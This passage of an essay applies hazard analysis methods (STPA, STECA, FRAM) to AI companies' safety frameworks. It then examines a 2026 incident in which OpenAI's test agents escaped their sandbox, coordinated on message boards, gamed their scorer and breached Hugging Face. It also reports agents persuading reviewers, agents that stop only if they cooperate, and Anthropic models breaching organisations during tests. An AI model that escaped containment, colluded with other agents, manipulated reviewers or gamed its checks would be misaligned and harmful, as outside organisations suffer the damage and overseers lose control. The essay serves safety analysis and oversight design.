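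This delay happened because it was unclear who had the right to decide and because the release process went ahead unless someone objected. Either cause might have been harmless alone. The chair could have ordered a hold on Friday if everyone had known she had the right to, and the confusion would only have delayed the release if the release team had needed explicit approval. Leveson and Thomas warn against merely listing causes, such as "unclear authority", because analysts can then overlook how they combine. Writing out the whole sequence makes the combination easier to notice.

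Analysts also have to consider correct orders that have no effect. Suppose the committee orders the hold in time and the release team closes the company's own service. A cloud provider that also sells the model has already received a copy, however, and opens access on Monday as planned. The diagram in step two did not include this provider, so the analysts would have to add it and ask the four questions about the orders it receives. According to the handbook, analysts should expect to repeat steps in this way, because later steps often reveal something missing from earlier ones.

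Each cause then becomes a requirement.

| What it explains | Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Further training makes the test results out of date. | Every test report must identify the exact version tested. The release system must reject any version without a matching report. |
| UCA-1 | Someone removes a bad result from the summary. | The testing team must send its full results directly to the committee. |
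| UCA-3 | Nobody is sure who can order a hold. | The charter must name one person who can order a hold alone, and a deputy for when that person is away. |
| UCA-3 | The release goes ahead unless someone objects. | The release team must have the committee's written approval before it opens access. |
| A hold that has no effect | The order does not reach the cloud provider. | A hold must apply to every company that offers the model, and each must confirm that it has closed access. |

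Anyone can trace a requirement in this table back through its cause to an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss. If someone later wants to drop the rule about matching version numbers because it slows down releases, the company can ask whether a model could still change between testing and release, rather than argue about whether the rule seems bureaucratic.

The requirements can create new problems. Requiring written approval for every release would make UCA-2 more likely, because urgent repairs to a model's safeguards would also have to wait for the committee. The company might therefore want a faster route for updates that only strengthen safeguards. The analysts would have to examine this route too, since a hurried release team might label an ordinary update as a repair.

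### What a threshold table would have shown

Suppose the company had only a threshold table, and one row required it to have classifiers and account checks in place before releasing a model that can give a novice significant help in making a known biological weapon. Suppose also that the ability and safeguards in this row are exactly right.

In the first scenario, the company would still have released the model without those safeguards, because the 1 March report put the model below the threshold and the committee would have seen no reason to apply the rule. In the second scenario, the testers found that the model had crossed the threshold, and the table listed the protection it needed but did not specify who should stop the release team on a Friday evening.

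None of the five requirements would have appeared in the threshold table, because they concern how the company acts on what it knows about a model. But the STPA analysis did not establish that help with biological weapons was the capability to worry about, or that classifiers were the right response. It assumed the company had some way to decide what safeguards a model's capabilities required. Mylius therefore suggests using STPA to complement capability thresholds, evaluations and emergency procedures, or to check them for gaps.

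The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, whose frameworks contain more than thresholds. Most specify when the company will test its models, and a good retesting rule could deal with the first scenario. A careful manager might also have thought of every requirement in the table without a special method. But STPA lets a reviewer check whether the analysts asked all four questions about each order, and see which ones they answered badly or left out.

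The choice of loss also limits what the analysis can find. L-1 concerns misuse of a released model, so a model that broke into another company's computers during testing would be outside its scope. Analysts would need to add another loss and hazard to cover this, and nothing in the four questions would lead them to do so.

### Does the extra work pay off?

An invented example can show how STPA works. Only real systems can provide evidence of whether it finds dangers that people would otherwise miss, because whoever invents an example already knows the causes.

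Leveson and Thomas say that many studies have compared STPA with older methods, including fault trees, HAZOP and a version of FMEA. In every comparison, according to them, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or accidents in which nothing failed. They say that in some cases the analysts did not know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

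These claims come from people who teach and promote the method, and the handbook refers readers to a collection of workshop presentations for details. Koessler and Schuett are more doubtful. They report that experts still dispute whether STPA is more useful than established techniques, and that it may find different causes rather than additional ones. They also say it takes a long time to learn and apply. They advise AI companies to start with bow-ties and use STPA for the more complex problems.

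The disagreement about how much work the analysis takes may partly depend on how much of a system analysts try to cover. The example covered one control action. A company with 15 control actions in its diagram would have 60 questions to answer, and if half of them revealed an unsafe action with two causes each, it would have 60 causes to address. But it could begin with the control actions that matter most. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google reported that finding these defects earlier would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is Google's own judgement in hindsight, and it concerns reliability rather than catastrophic harm.

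On this evidence, an AI company could reasonably try STPA on a few important decisions, such as releasing a model or shutting one down, while keeping its other methods. Even if STPA only finds different causes, a company that uses it alongside a bow-tie will know about more causes than it would from the bow-tie alone.

The fourth step, building scenarios, depends most on the analysts' imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to write scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers check a set of scenarios for gaps, much as they can already do with the four questions.

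Koessler and Schuett also expect STPA to be more useful for controlling AI systems than for aligning them, that is, getting them to pursue the right goals. This fits how the method works. Analysts can list the instructions that people and software give a model and the reports that come back, but they cannot diagram the model's own reasoning in the same way because nobody understands it well enough.

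### STECA and FRAM

STPA requires a fairly clear idea of who controls what. Outsiders often have only a company's published documents, and insiders may find that people don't work the way the diagram shows. Two related methods deal with these situations.

*Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) examines a document that describes how a system is supposed to work, usually before anyone has built it. Carlucci and colleagues, who take the method from work by Fleming in 2015, describe three things that analysts look for:

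- whether each control loop is complete, with a controller, an action and feedback
- whether the document assigns the responsibilities that safety depends on
- whether controllers who share a task have a way to coordinate.

Suppose the invented company's framework says that "the company will hold a release if testing reveals a serious risk". An analyst using STECA would point out that the sentence has an action but no controller, since it doesn't specify who orders the hold. If the framework also doesn't explain how the committee learns about further training, feedback is missing too. The company may well have settled both points internally, but the analysis still gives an outsider specific questions to ask.

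Carlucci and colleagues take the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) from Hollnagel (2012). Analysts use it to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. They divide the work into functions, such as testing a model or approving its release. For each function, they describe up to six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it and how much time it has. The output of one function often feeds into another, so a small variation in the first can affect the second.

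For example, suppose the invented company plans for ten days between the test report and the release, so that the committee can study the results. The testers finish three days late because the model is unusually complicated. The summary takes two days longer than planned, the committee postpones its meeting by three days because of a holiday, and the sales department brings the release forward by two. Each change is normal and breaks no rule, but together they use up all ten days. The committee now has to decide on the day of the release, without time to read the report properly.

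STPA might have identified a late report as one cause of a late hold. FRAM is better suited to showing how several small changes accumulate, especially if they have a common cause, such as pressure to release quickly. To use FRAM well, analysts need to watch how people actually work, which outsiders can rarely do at an AI company. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it is a poor guide to a model that deliberately works around its safeguards.

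Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM. STECA identifies gaps in the documents that an STPA analyst would have to fill with assumptions, and FRAM examines how a design that looks sound could deteriorate in everyday use.

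## What hazard analysis has found when applied to AI companies

In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA, STPA and FRAM to the same fictional company, whose employees use an AI agent to write and change the company's code. They based the company on real documents, including the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, these companies' published reports on their models, and the laws that apply to them. The researchers wanted to know how people at such a company could lose control, meaning that they could no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

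The analysis assumes that the company already has reasonable protections. Employees review code the agent writes before adding it to the shared codebase, at least some agents run in sandboxes, and automated monitors pass suspicious activity to human reviewers. The analysis looks for dangers that remain despite these protections.

### What the published rules leave out

AI companies don't publish the kind of overall system description that STECA examines, so the researchers wrote one by combining their sources. They then listed its control actions in a 21-row table, recording who or what takes each action, what it affects and what feedback that person or program receives. Where the sources didn't cover a point of governance, the researchers recorded a gap instead of guessing, except for practices so common in the industry that their omission wouldn't suggest a company lacked them.

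This revealed about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The sources describe day-to-day controls such as monitoring and code review in some detail, and the gaps there are mostly about whether a control is strong enough, for example whether human reviewers can keep up with the amount of code. The sources cover in much less detail who sets the rules and who can change course.

| What the sources describe | What they leave out |
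|---|---|
| A model's access to sensitive internal systems, which can widen over time | Who maintains the policy on access |
| Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter | Who does this |
| Pausing or restricting a model, or falling back on a weaker, trusted one | Who gives the order, and on what information |
| Reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Who sends the report |
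| Access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated code tests and sandboxes | Who writes the rules that each of these enforces |

The last gap is easy to underestimate. Suppose a company lets its agent run only the commands on a list, and every week some team makes a reasonable request to add one more. After a year the list has 52 new entries, and the agent may be able to combine them into something that nobody would have approved. Code reviewers wouldn't notice because they examine one change at a time, so someone has to be responsible for the list as a whole.

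The sources specify who can let a model run inside the company before a full audit, but not who can pause it later if people lose confidence in it. The power to pause is the more urgent one, since an officer who makes occasional decisions about scaling may not be available when an agent misbehaves at night. Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named officer can expand a model's deployment but nobody has the matching authority to reduce it. This is too strong, because in one row of their own table the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

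The researchers acknowledge that a company may have assigned all these jobs without saying so publicly. California law requires two of the unassigned jobs, the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so somebody presumably does them. Because the company is a composite, the results don't show which real companies have which gaps.

Hazard analysis gives outsiders precise questions to ask AI companies. In a second pass, the researchers turned the gaps into requirements and checked these against other evidence, such as academic research and whistleblowers' accounts. They marked each requirement as met, violated or unknown, and treated every unknown as something the companies should disclose. A company can answer "Who can order an agent to stop, and what information do they have?" in two sentences, but it is harder to reply so briefly to a general complaint that its framework is vague.

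### A stop order that comes too late

For the STPA, the researchers drew a control structure with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. The agent counts as a controller because it writes code and runs commands. They listed six losses and eight hazards, then applied the four STPA questions to seven control actions.

One of these actions is an order from the safety team to shut down a running copy of the agent. It is unsafe if it arrives after the agent has already produced something harmful. The researchers trace this to several possible causes:

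- The team recognises the problem, but its approval process takes too long.
- A warning exists but is stuck in a queue.
- The warning reaches the team among so many routine alerts that nobody notices it.
- Automated systems have already picked up the agent's output and passed it on.

The delay could last hours, according to company figures in the sources behind the analysis. A person reviewed suspicious activity roughly 30 minutes after an interaction ended, while agents sometimes worked on a task for hours or a whole day. If an agent makes a harmful change one hour into an eight-hour task and the monitor examines the work only at the end, the reviewer sees the change seven and a half hours after the agent made it. By then other code may depend on the change, even though the monitor, the reviewer and the off switch have all worked as designed.

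The researchers derive a requirement from this hazard that oversight must be faster than the agent for any action that affects safety. A company that can't meet this requirement has to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. This is much more demanding than a promise to monitor, and an auditor could test it by comparing how long oversight takes with how long the agent takes to act.

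Three months later, something similar happened at OpenAI, when a training run continued for about two and a half hours after an employee acknowledged the alert. This is some evidence that the analysis deals with real problems, but not strong evidence, because a late stop is a fairly obvious danger and the paper did not predict where or how one would occur.

Other scenarios on the list are less obvious. In one, the shutdown works only if the agent cooperates. In another, the agent stops but the programs it started keep running. OpenAI's Control Room deals with the first but apparently not the second. A company could use such a list to check the design of an off switch before building it.

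### How good safeguards wear down

The FRAM analysis divided the invented company's work into six functions. Four are activities: developing software with the agent, generating the code, adding it to the codebase and monitoring the agent. The other two, the computing infrastructure and the company's policies, provide the conditions for those activities.

The policies affect all four activities, so pressure on the policies can weaken every safeguard at once, even if each decision is sensible at the time. For example, employees want to work faster, so the company grants more exceptions to its limits on permissions. Analysts tire of alerts and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same, but each reviewer has more and more code to check.

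When several checks deteriorate at once, the company's overall miss rate can rise much faster than that of any single check. If three independent checks each miss one problem in ten, one problem in 1,000 gets past all of them. If each check deteriorates until it misses two in ten, eight in 1,000 get through. Each team would find that its own check missed twice as many problems, while the company missed eight times as many. The company would miss even more if the same pressures had caused all three checks to miss the same kinds of problems.

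An upgrade to a new model can suddenly cause a similar mismatch, because analysts adjust their monitors to the current model's behaviour. For example, a monitor might raise an alert whenever an agent opens more than 50 files, because the old model rarely needed to. If the new model routinely opens hundreds, the analysts get so many false alarms that they raise the limit, and they no longer have a good idea of what suspicious behaviour would look like. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this could happen when employees get a new model before the company has finished testing it or updated its monitors.

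They describe two other patterns. As agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, people increasingly judge new code against standards that earlier agents helped to set, including any mistakes those agents made consistently. Reviewers who read an agent's explanation along with its code also tend to check whether the code does what the explanation claims rather than whether it is safe, and even a careful reviewer with plenty of time could make this mistake.

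A published framework could describe every safeguard accurately without showing any of this deterioration. The researchers therefore want companies to regularly report figures such as the share of agent activity they monitor, the time between an alert and an intervention, the amount of code agents write relative to how much reviewers can check, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Some of these figures would help an attacker, so the public would get summaries and an auditor would see the details in confidence.

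The FRAM results are the most speculative of the three, because the researchers had only documents about how the work was meant to be done and could not watch people do it. Nobody has confirmed that any real company's safeguards are drifting in this way. The researchers discarded two patterns that seemed weak, one because the company's assumed protections made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

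### From a list of hazards to a better framework

Mylius demonstrated STPA on an AI agent that helps with research inside a company, and found possible causes of harm ranging from software bugs to commercial pressure. He then suggested how STPA results could improve each of the usual parts of a safety framework.

His demonstration includes a good example for *emergency procedures*. A team detects that the agent is trying to send confidential code out of the company, but delays the shutdown because urgent research would suffer. The team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and the security staff have no authority to overrule the research managers. A rule that only requires shutting down the model if it tries to steal data would not prevent this delay. The company would have to give the security staff that authority in advance, and the research managers would have to know about it.

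For *mitigations*, he describes a human reviewer whom the agent persuades to approve work that the reviewer would otherwise have found suspicious. The technical cause is that the agent has a way to influence the reviewer, and the human cause is that the reviewer can be influenced. The company could reduce the danger by rotating reviewers, so that none builds a relationship with the agent, and by having a second person check decisions about suspicious work.

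The link to capability thresholds is less developed. Mylius suggests that when a scenario depends on what a model can do, the company may need a threshold for that ability, but he doesn't work through an example. The reviewer case could supply one. The danger grows as models become more persuasive, so a company could measure how often a model talks trained reviewers into approving bad work, and require a second reviewer for any model that does so above a certain rate. The company would have learned from STPA that it needed a threshold, but it would still have to choose the rate by other means, such as a limit on acceptable risk.

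Mylius also shows how to build a safety case from an STPA. The main claim, that the system is safe to deploy, depends on claims that the company has prevented each loss. Each of those depends on claims about the hazards that could lead to the loss, then the ways each control action could be unsafe, then the scenarios behind each unsafe action. The lowest level is evidence that a mitigation deals with each scenario. This structure partly provides a way to find how a claim could fail, which safety cases otherwise lack. The company can also use it to identify which claims to re-examine when it changes part of the system. If the analysts left a loss out of the STPA, the safety case would omit it too.

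These are proposals, and Mylius calls for worked examples to show whether each link is worth the effort. He adds that companies could share their scenarios with governments, which could use them to plan and rehearse for a serious incident.

### Google's experience with its own services

Better evidence that STPA finds real flaws comes from outside AI safety. Google uses the method to prevent outages in its online services and has published much more about this than the pilot study that Mylius cites.

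*The Evolution of SRE at Google*, an article published by USENIX, describes a 2021 outage. A program at Google automatically lowers a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than that. The program received far too low a usage figure for one critical service, so it scheduled a large cut. Google had built in a delay of several weeks to give people time to object, but no one was told that the cut was coming. The cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

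The program did what its designers intended, but they had paid more attention to how it calculated a new quota than to where its information came from. Google's engineers have often found this imbalance, and say STPA has helped them anticipate similar problems in many other systems. They report that an analysis takes weeks of engineers' time, and that their analyses have together uncovered hundreds of scenarios, which they were able to address before an outage.

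A smaller case comes from *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, an episode of Google's podcast on software reliability. Klein, an engineer on Google Maps, asked a team for 90 minutes to analyse a program they had designed but not yet built. The program would read a file of current road closures, compare it with the previous file and add any new closures to the map. They found about three gaps in the design.

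One gap arises when a road closure first appears in the second file and the program's request to add it to the map fails. When the third file arrives, the program compares it with the second, finds no difference and does nothing. The road stays open on the map, and Google directs drivers onto a road closed for a parade. The designers had wrongly assumed that the previous file always matched the map. STPA's fourth step is meant to uncover this kind of false belief.

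Klein says everyone had approved this design before the session, so STPA found flaws that Google's ordinary review had missed. But the team spent another hour and a half thinking about what could go wrong, and any careful discussion of that length might have found the same flaws. All of Google's evidence comes from people who promote STPA inside the company, and they don't report what another method would have found with the same effort.

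Evidence on AI systems themselves is more limited. Mylius cites *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which used STPA in case studies to trace how unsafe control actions could arise in AI systems with narrower purposes than a frontier model. Such studies show that engineers can apply STPA to AI, but not that it works better than what companies do now.

Google is also the clearest example of an AI company that says it uses STPA. It says it uses a related method for investigating accidents too, and two of its employees helped teach an STPA workshop at MIT in March 2026 (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*). These accounts concern the reliability of software services, not the dangers of frontier models. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes no systematic method for finding hazards, but the company could ask for help from colleagues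 elsewhere in Google who already know one.

### Cost, expertise and subjectivity

The published projects give some idea of how much work hazard analysis takes. Besides Google's project, there is one described in *STPA for Program Management* (2025), which analysed a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the head of the programme met for about an hour a week over four months. The presenters considered the result accurate but not exhaustive.

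| Project | Effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Road closures on Google Maps | 90 minutes with the developers | About three design gaps |
| Training programme on generative AI | About 50 hours in total | An accurate but incomplete analysis |
| Complex systems at Google | Weeks of engineers' time per analysis | Hundreds of scenarios across all the analyses |
| Google's reliability pilot, as cited by Mylius | Two engineers, part-time for five months | Defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents |

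A frontier AI company could easily afford any of these, so cost is a poor reason not to try the method. Acting on the results could cost far more. If an analysis showed that a company's agents worked faster than its reviewers, the company would have to slow the agents down or pay for better monitoring. It would also need to repeat parts of the analysis whenever its models or procedures changed, although Mylius expects it could reuse much of the earlier work.

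Expertise is a more serious obstacle. Mylius estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks, and notes that courses and consultants are available. But Holthaus explains in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that beginners need considerable effort to learn the theory and then guidance from someone experienced. Participants in a two-day workshop at Google struggled to draw a control structure with the right amount of detail. Only about half of those who registered for a later three-day workshop attended, and most who came never tried STPA on their own systems. An AI company would probably do better to hire one or two experienced analysts to work with its engineers than to send all its engineers on a course.

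Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. Neither they nor Mylius had a second team repeat the work, so nobody knows how much the results would differ. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to generate about 250 detailed scenarios and sort them into general types. They checked the output, but acknowledge that using the models could have skewed which scenarios they considered.

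Their most consequential choice was which losses to consider. All six are losses to the company, ranging from stolen research and lost revenue to losing control of its own code. They treat deaths among the public as a loss to society and leave them to a separate, higher level of analysis. This keeps the analysis manageable, but it sets aside catastrophic harm to the public, which is the main reason the frameworks exist. A regulator who started from that loss would draw a wider boundary around the system and probably find other hazards.

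Other people can at least challenge such judgements when the analysts publish their work. Readers can tell that the paper's claim about authority to restrict a model is too strong because the researchers published their full table, which includes a row that contradicts the claim.

Deliberate opposition is harder to deal with, and FRAM isn't designed for it. STPA can include deliberate acts, as Mylius's scenarios do, but only those the analysts think of. A capable model might get around a control in a way they hadn't imagined.

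Neither study shows whether STPA would reveal anything an AI company doesn't already know. Carlucci and colleagues compare their findings with what tests of a model would reveal, and no biology exam or hacking benchmark would uncover a missing chain of command. But companies also have security engineers and incident teams, who may already know about slow approvals and overloaded reviewers. The researchers decline to rank the hazards by importance because only the companies have the records needed to estimate how often each one occurs.

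Mylius proposes a trial that could settle much of this. A company would assign one or two people to a single threat model. They would interview the employees who know the system best, carry out the analysis, and compare the hazards they found with the company's existing list. The company would record how long this took and how severe any new hazards were. If the analysts found no new hazards, the company would have a good reason not to extend the method.

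## A test of the argument: the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

A real accident is another way to check whether an AI company would learn anything new from hazard analysis. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had a safety framework that tracked hacking ability. If the critics are right, this danger was missing from the framework, and a structured search would have had a good chance of finding it.

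### From a note to a break-in

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of the breach. The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, in which they must exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. Each agent should have worked alone in a sandbox with no internet access. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the damage came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be very persistent.

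On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents in a shared software store. Others found it and left their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had used the store to get onto the internet without permission, and an internal team had noticed.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. The next day OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store, so the company took it offline and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

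Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

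Most of these agents were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had already worked out their flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had done it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

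KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal network. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found the connection to the breach and told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

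The evidence is stronger for what the agents did than for what people at OpenAI knew. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, though they relied heavily on AI to read them. Their investigation did not cover the events in training or OpenAI's response, so readers have only OpenAI's own account of who knew what in May, June and July.

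### What the framework covered

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, was in force. It required safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with High cyber capability, but OpenAI never meant to release the research model. It also called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High capability, but only a few employees used the research model.

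The framework required safeguards during development only for a model at the Critical level, but a company usually finds out whether a model is Critical by testing it. The protections that would have made ExploitGym safer therefore depended partly on the results of tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI could have avoided this by adding protections as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, as it did for Astra in August.

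The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that a plain reading of the framework put the models at Critical, since they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this. Even if he was right, much of the evidence came from the breach itself, so the rule would have taken effect too late to prevent it.

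The framework's approach to testing also contributed to the danger. Like most good frameworks, it called for tests that bring out everything a model can do, so OpenAI ran the evaluation without the classifiers that stop customers from using its models for advanced hacking. This was reasonable, because otherwise the test would have measured the classifiers as well as the model. But it meant that a model that was good at hacking ran without its usual safeguards, and the framework's thresholds did not address whether the test itself was safe.

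Constantin slightly overstated the problem in writing that the model that escaped was never being monitored. OpenAI's security tools monitored the network and raised the alerts in June and July, but OpenAI had no monitor that examined the agents' reasoning and actions. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI acknowledged this gap in October.

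OpenAI had to turn off the classifiers to measure the model's full ability, but it could still have run these monitors, because a monitor can watch an agent without blocking its work. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product on recordings of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

### Three decisions about stopping

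In STPA's terms, the loss and hazard could look like this:

**Loss:** People outside the company have their systems broken into or their data stolen.

**Hazard:** A model that can attack computers is running without its usual safeguards, and it can reach systems outside its task.

Neither statement depends on the model having bad intentions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue". According to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, she thought people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward for a task the models had been told to do. An engineer can accept this and still call the situation hazardous, just as petrol vapour is hazardous without having any intentions.

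The most important control action was an order to stop the evaluation. OpenAI had three clear opportunities to use it well.

| Date | What responders knew | What OpenAI did | Why it was unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents were using a message board and the software store to move around the network. | It let the run continue. | Missing: nobody ordered a stop. |
| 5–7 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the store. | It closed the known routes and resumed cyber evaluations. | Wrong duration: the stop ended while agents could still find another way out. |
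| 19–20 July | Internal accounts were behaving unusually. | It investigated, then stopped ExploitGym. | Too late: the attack on Hugging Face had ended a week earlier. |

Missing feedback helps explain the second decision. One team had seen the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or understand why communication between agents mattered. They treated the problem as a software security flaw, fixed the flaw and reopened the evaluation, and agents were back on the internet within a day. If the leaders had believed they were dealing with a group of agents that would keep looking for a way out, they would have had a reason to keep the evaluation closed.

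Even after the last alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the agents were not stopped immediately. According to the report's timeline, they were reading 956 stored secrets about two hours and 40 minutes later, and within four hours they had taken control of an underlying machine.

OpenAI's plan for preventing a repeat includes setting triggers for escalating misbehaviour and clarifying who can decide to pause or terminate an activity. Both are typical results of STPA's fourth step.

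### Could analysts have listed it beforehand?

A team using STPA could have found this hazard fairly directly. Switching off a model's safeguards for a test is a control action, so the team would have asked when doing so could be dangerous. One obvious answer is when the model can reach systems outside the test. The team would then have looked for causes by asking how a model without internet access could gain it, and what a persistent model might do if its task were impossible.

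Public evidence could have helped with both questions. OpenAI has studied *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, for about a decade. In September 2024, its system card for the o1 model described a hacking test in which the target had failed to start. The model got the flag anyway by exploiting a misconfigured part of the test system, though it didn't attack another company. The ExploitGym paper had also said that some of its tasks might be impossible.

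OpenAI also had internal evidence from the model it had switched off for repeatedly getting past its restrictions. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* calls this kind of behaviour "the most classic alignment failure of all" and argues that none of it was really unexpected. But OpenAI published its account of the model only the day before it disclosed its role in the breach, as attacksurfaceai notes, so outsiders could not have used it as a warning.

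Analysts would have been much less likely to predict that hundreds of agents with different tasks would divide up the work and pursue a common goal. When one agent hesitated because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But analysts wouldn't have needed to foresee this coordination, because a rule to stop any run whose agents got past the sandbox would have worked whether one agent escaped or 700 did.

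The result of an STPA depends on which system and losses the analysts choose to study. Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent and considered only the company's own losses. A team that made the same choices could have missed the danger to Hugging Face. To find that danger, a company would have had to include its own safety tests in the system and count losses to other organisations.

### Hindsight and a low ranking

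Hindsight makes the hazard look easier to foresee than it would have been in June. OpenAI describes the incident as involving "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. A hazard analysis might have produced hundreds of scenarios, with this one somewhere in the middle of the list.

There is also a good argument that OpenAI had already identified the hazard. According to its incident report, the network controls around the sandboxes were there partly to prevent unauthorised outside connections, so the engineers who built them evidently knew that an agent might try to get out. The framework's thresholds did not cover this danger. That omission supports the critics' claim about what companies publish, but the controls count against the stronger claim that OpenAI had failed to identify the danger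 at all.

Analysts might also have listed the hazard and ranked it low. If they had estimated a 2% chance each year of an escape that did $10 million of damage, the expected loss would have been $200,000 a year, far less than the harm that a framework for catastrophic risks is meant to prevent. That ranking would have been defensible. The real breach killed nobody, and nothing suggests that its damage came close to the hundreds of billions of dollars in Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe.

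But a low ranking would still have justified precautions that delay research only a little, such as stopping an evaluation for a few days, which OpenAI did in early July. If the hazard had appeared on a list with a rule attached, such as "stop the run if isolated agents make contact with each other", the staff on call on 27 June would not have had to work out its importance.

The fairest way to allow for hindsight is to judge each decision by what people knew at the time. On 27 June the responders knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating and moving around the network in ways nobody had intended. That was enough to show that the test's isolation had failed, even if they could not foresee the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that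 the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The breach therefore supports the case for the later steps of a hazard analysis more than for the first, which is to name the danger. OpenAI could probably have done that without a special method. It had more to gain from working out who needed to know about an escape, who could stop the run and what would have to change before the run could resume.

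### The replay

In October OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. Business Today reported that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Even if staff had taken two and a half hours to act on the alert, as they did in September, they would have stopped the agents more than 27 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the activity, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

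OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also knew what the monitors needed to find, and during its investigation it had improved its techniques for recognising the types of behaviour involved in this incident. If the replayed system benefited from that work, the test may overstate how well it would detect incidents its designers had never seen. A fairer test would use such incidents, mixed with ordinary runs to measure how often the system raises false alarms.

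What the result shows also depends on when OpenAI started counting. The incident report records agents reaching an outside website just after midnight on 8 July, about three days before they got into Hugging Face's servers. A warning only a little more than 30 hours ahead would fit better with a later escape, on the night of 9 July. If OpenAI counted from that escape, the result doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the earlier contact.

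An alert also does not guarantee that staff will stop a run. OpenAI investigated an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue. The replay supports the view that missing feedback was one cause of the accident, but it cannot show that staff would have acted on better feedback. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule makes such action more likely.

### Anthropic's tests and the same hazard

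Anthropic's safety tests also harmed outsiders. Infosecurity Magazine reported in a headline that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. They involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

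Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, while OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the software around them. An engineer who classified the accidents by these causes might put Anthropic's under human error and recommend a better checklist, and put OpenAI's under software security and recommend a software update.

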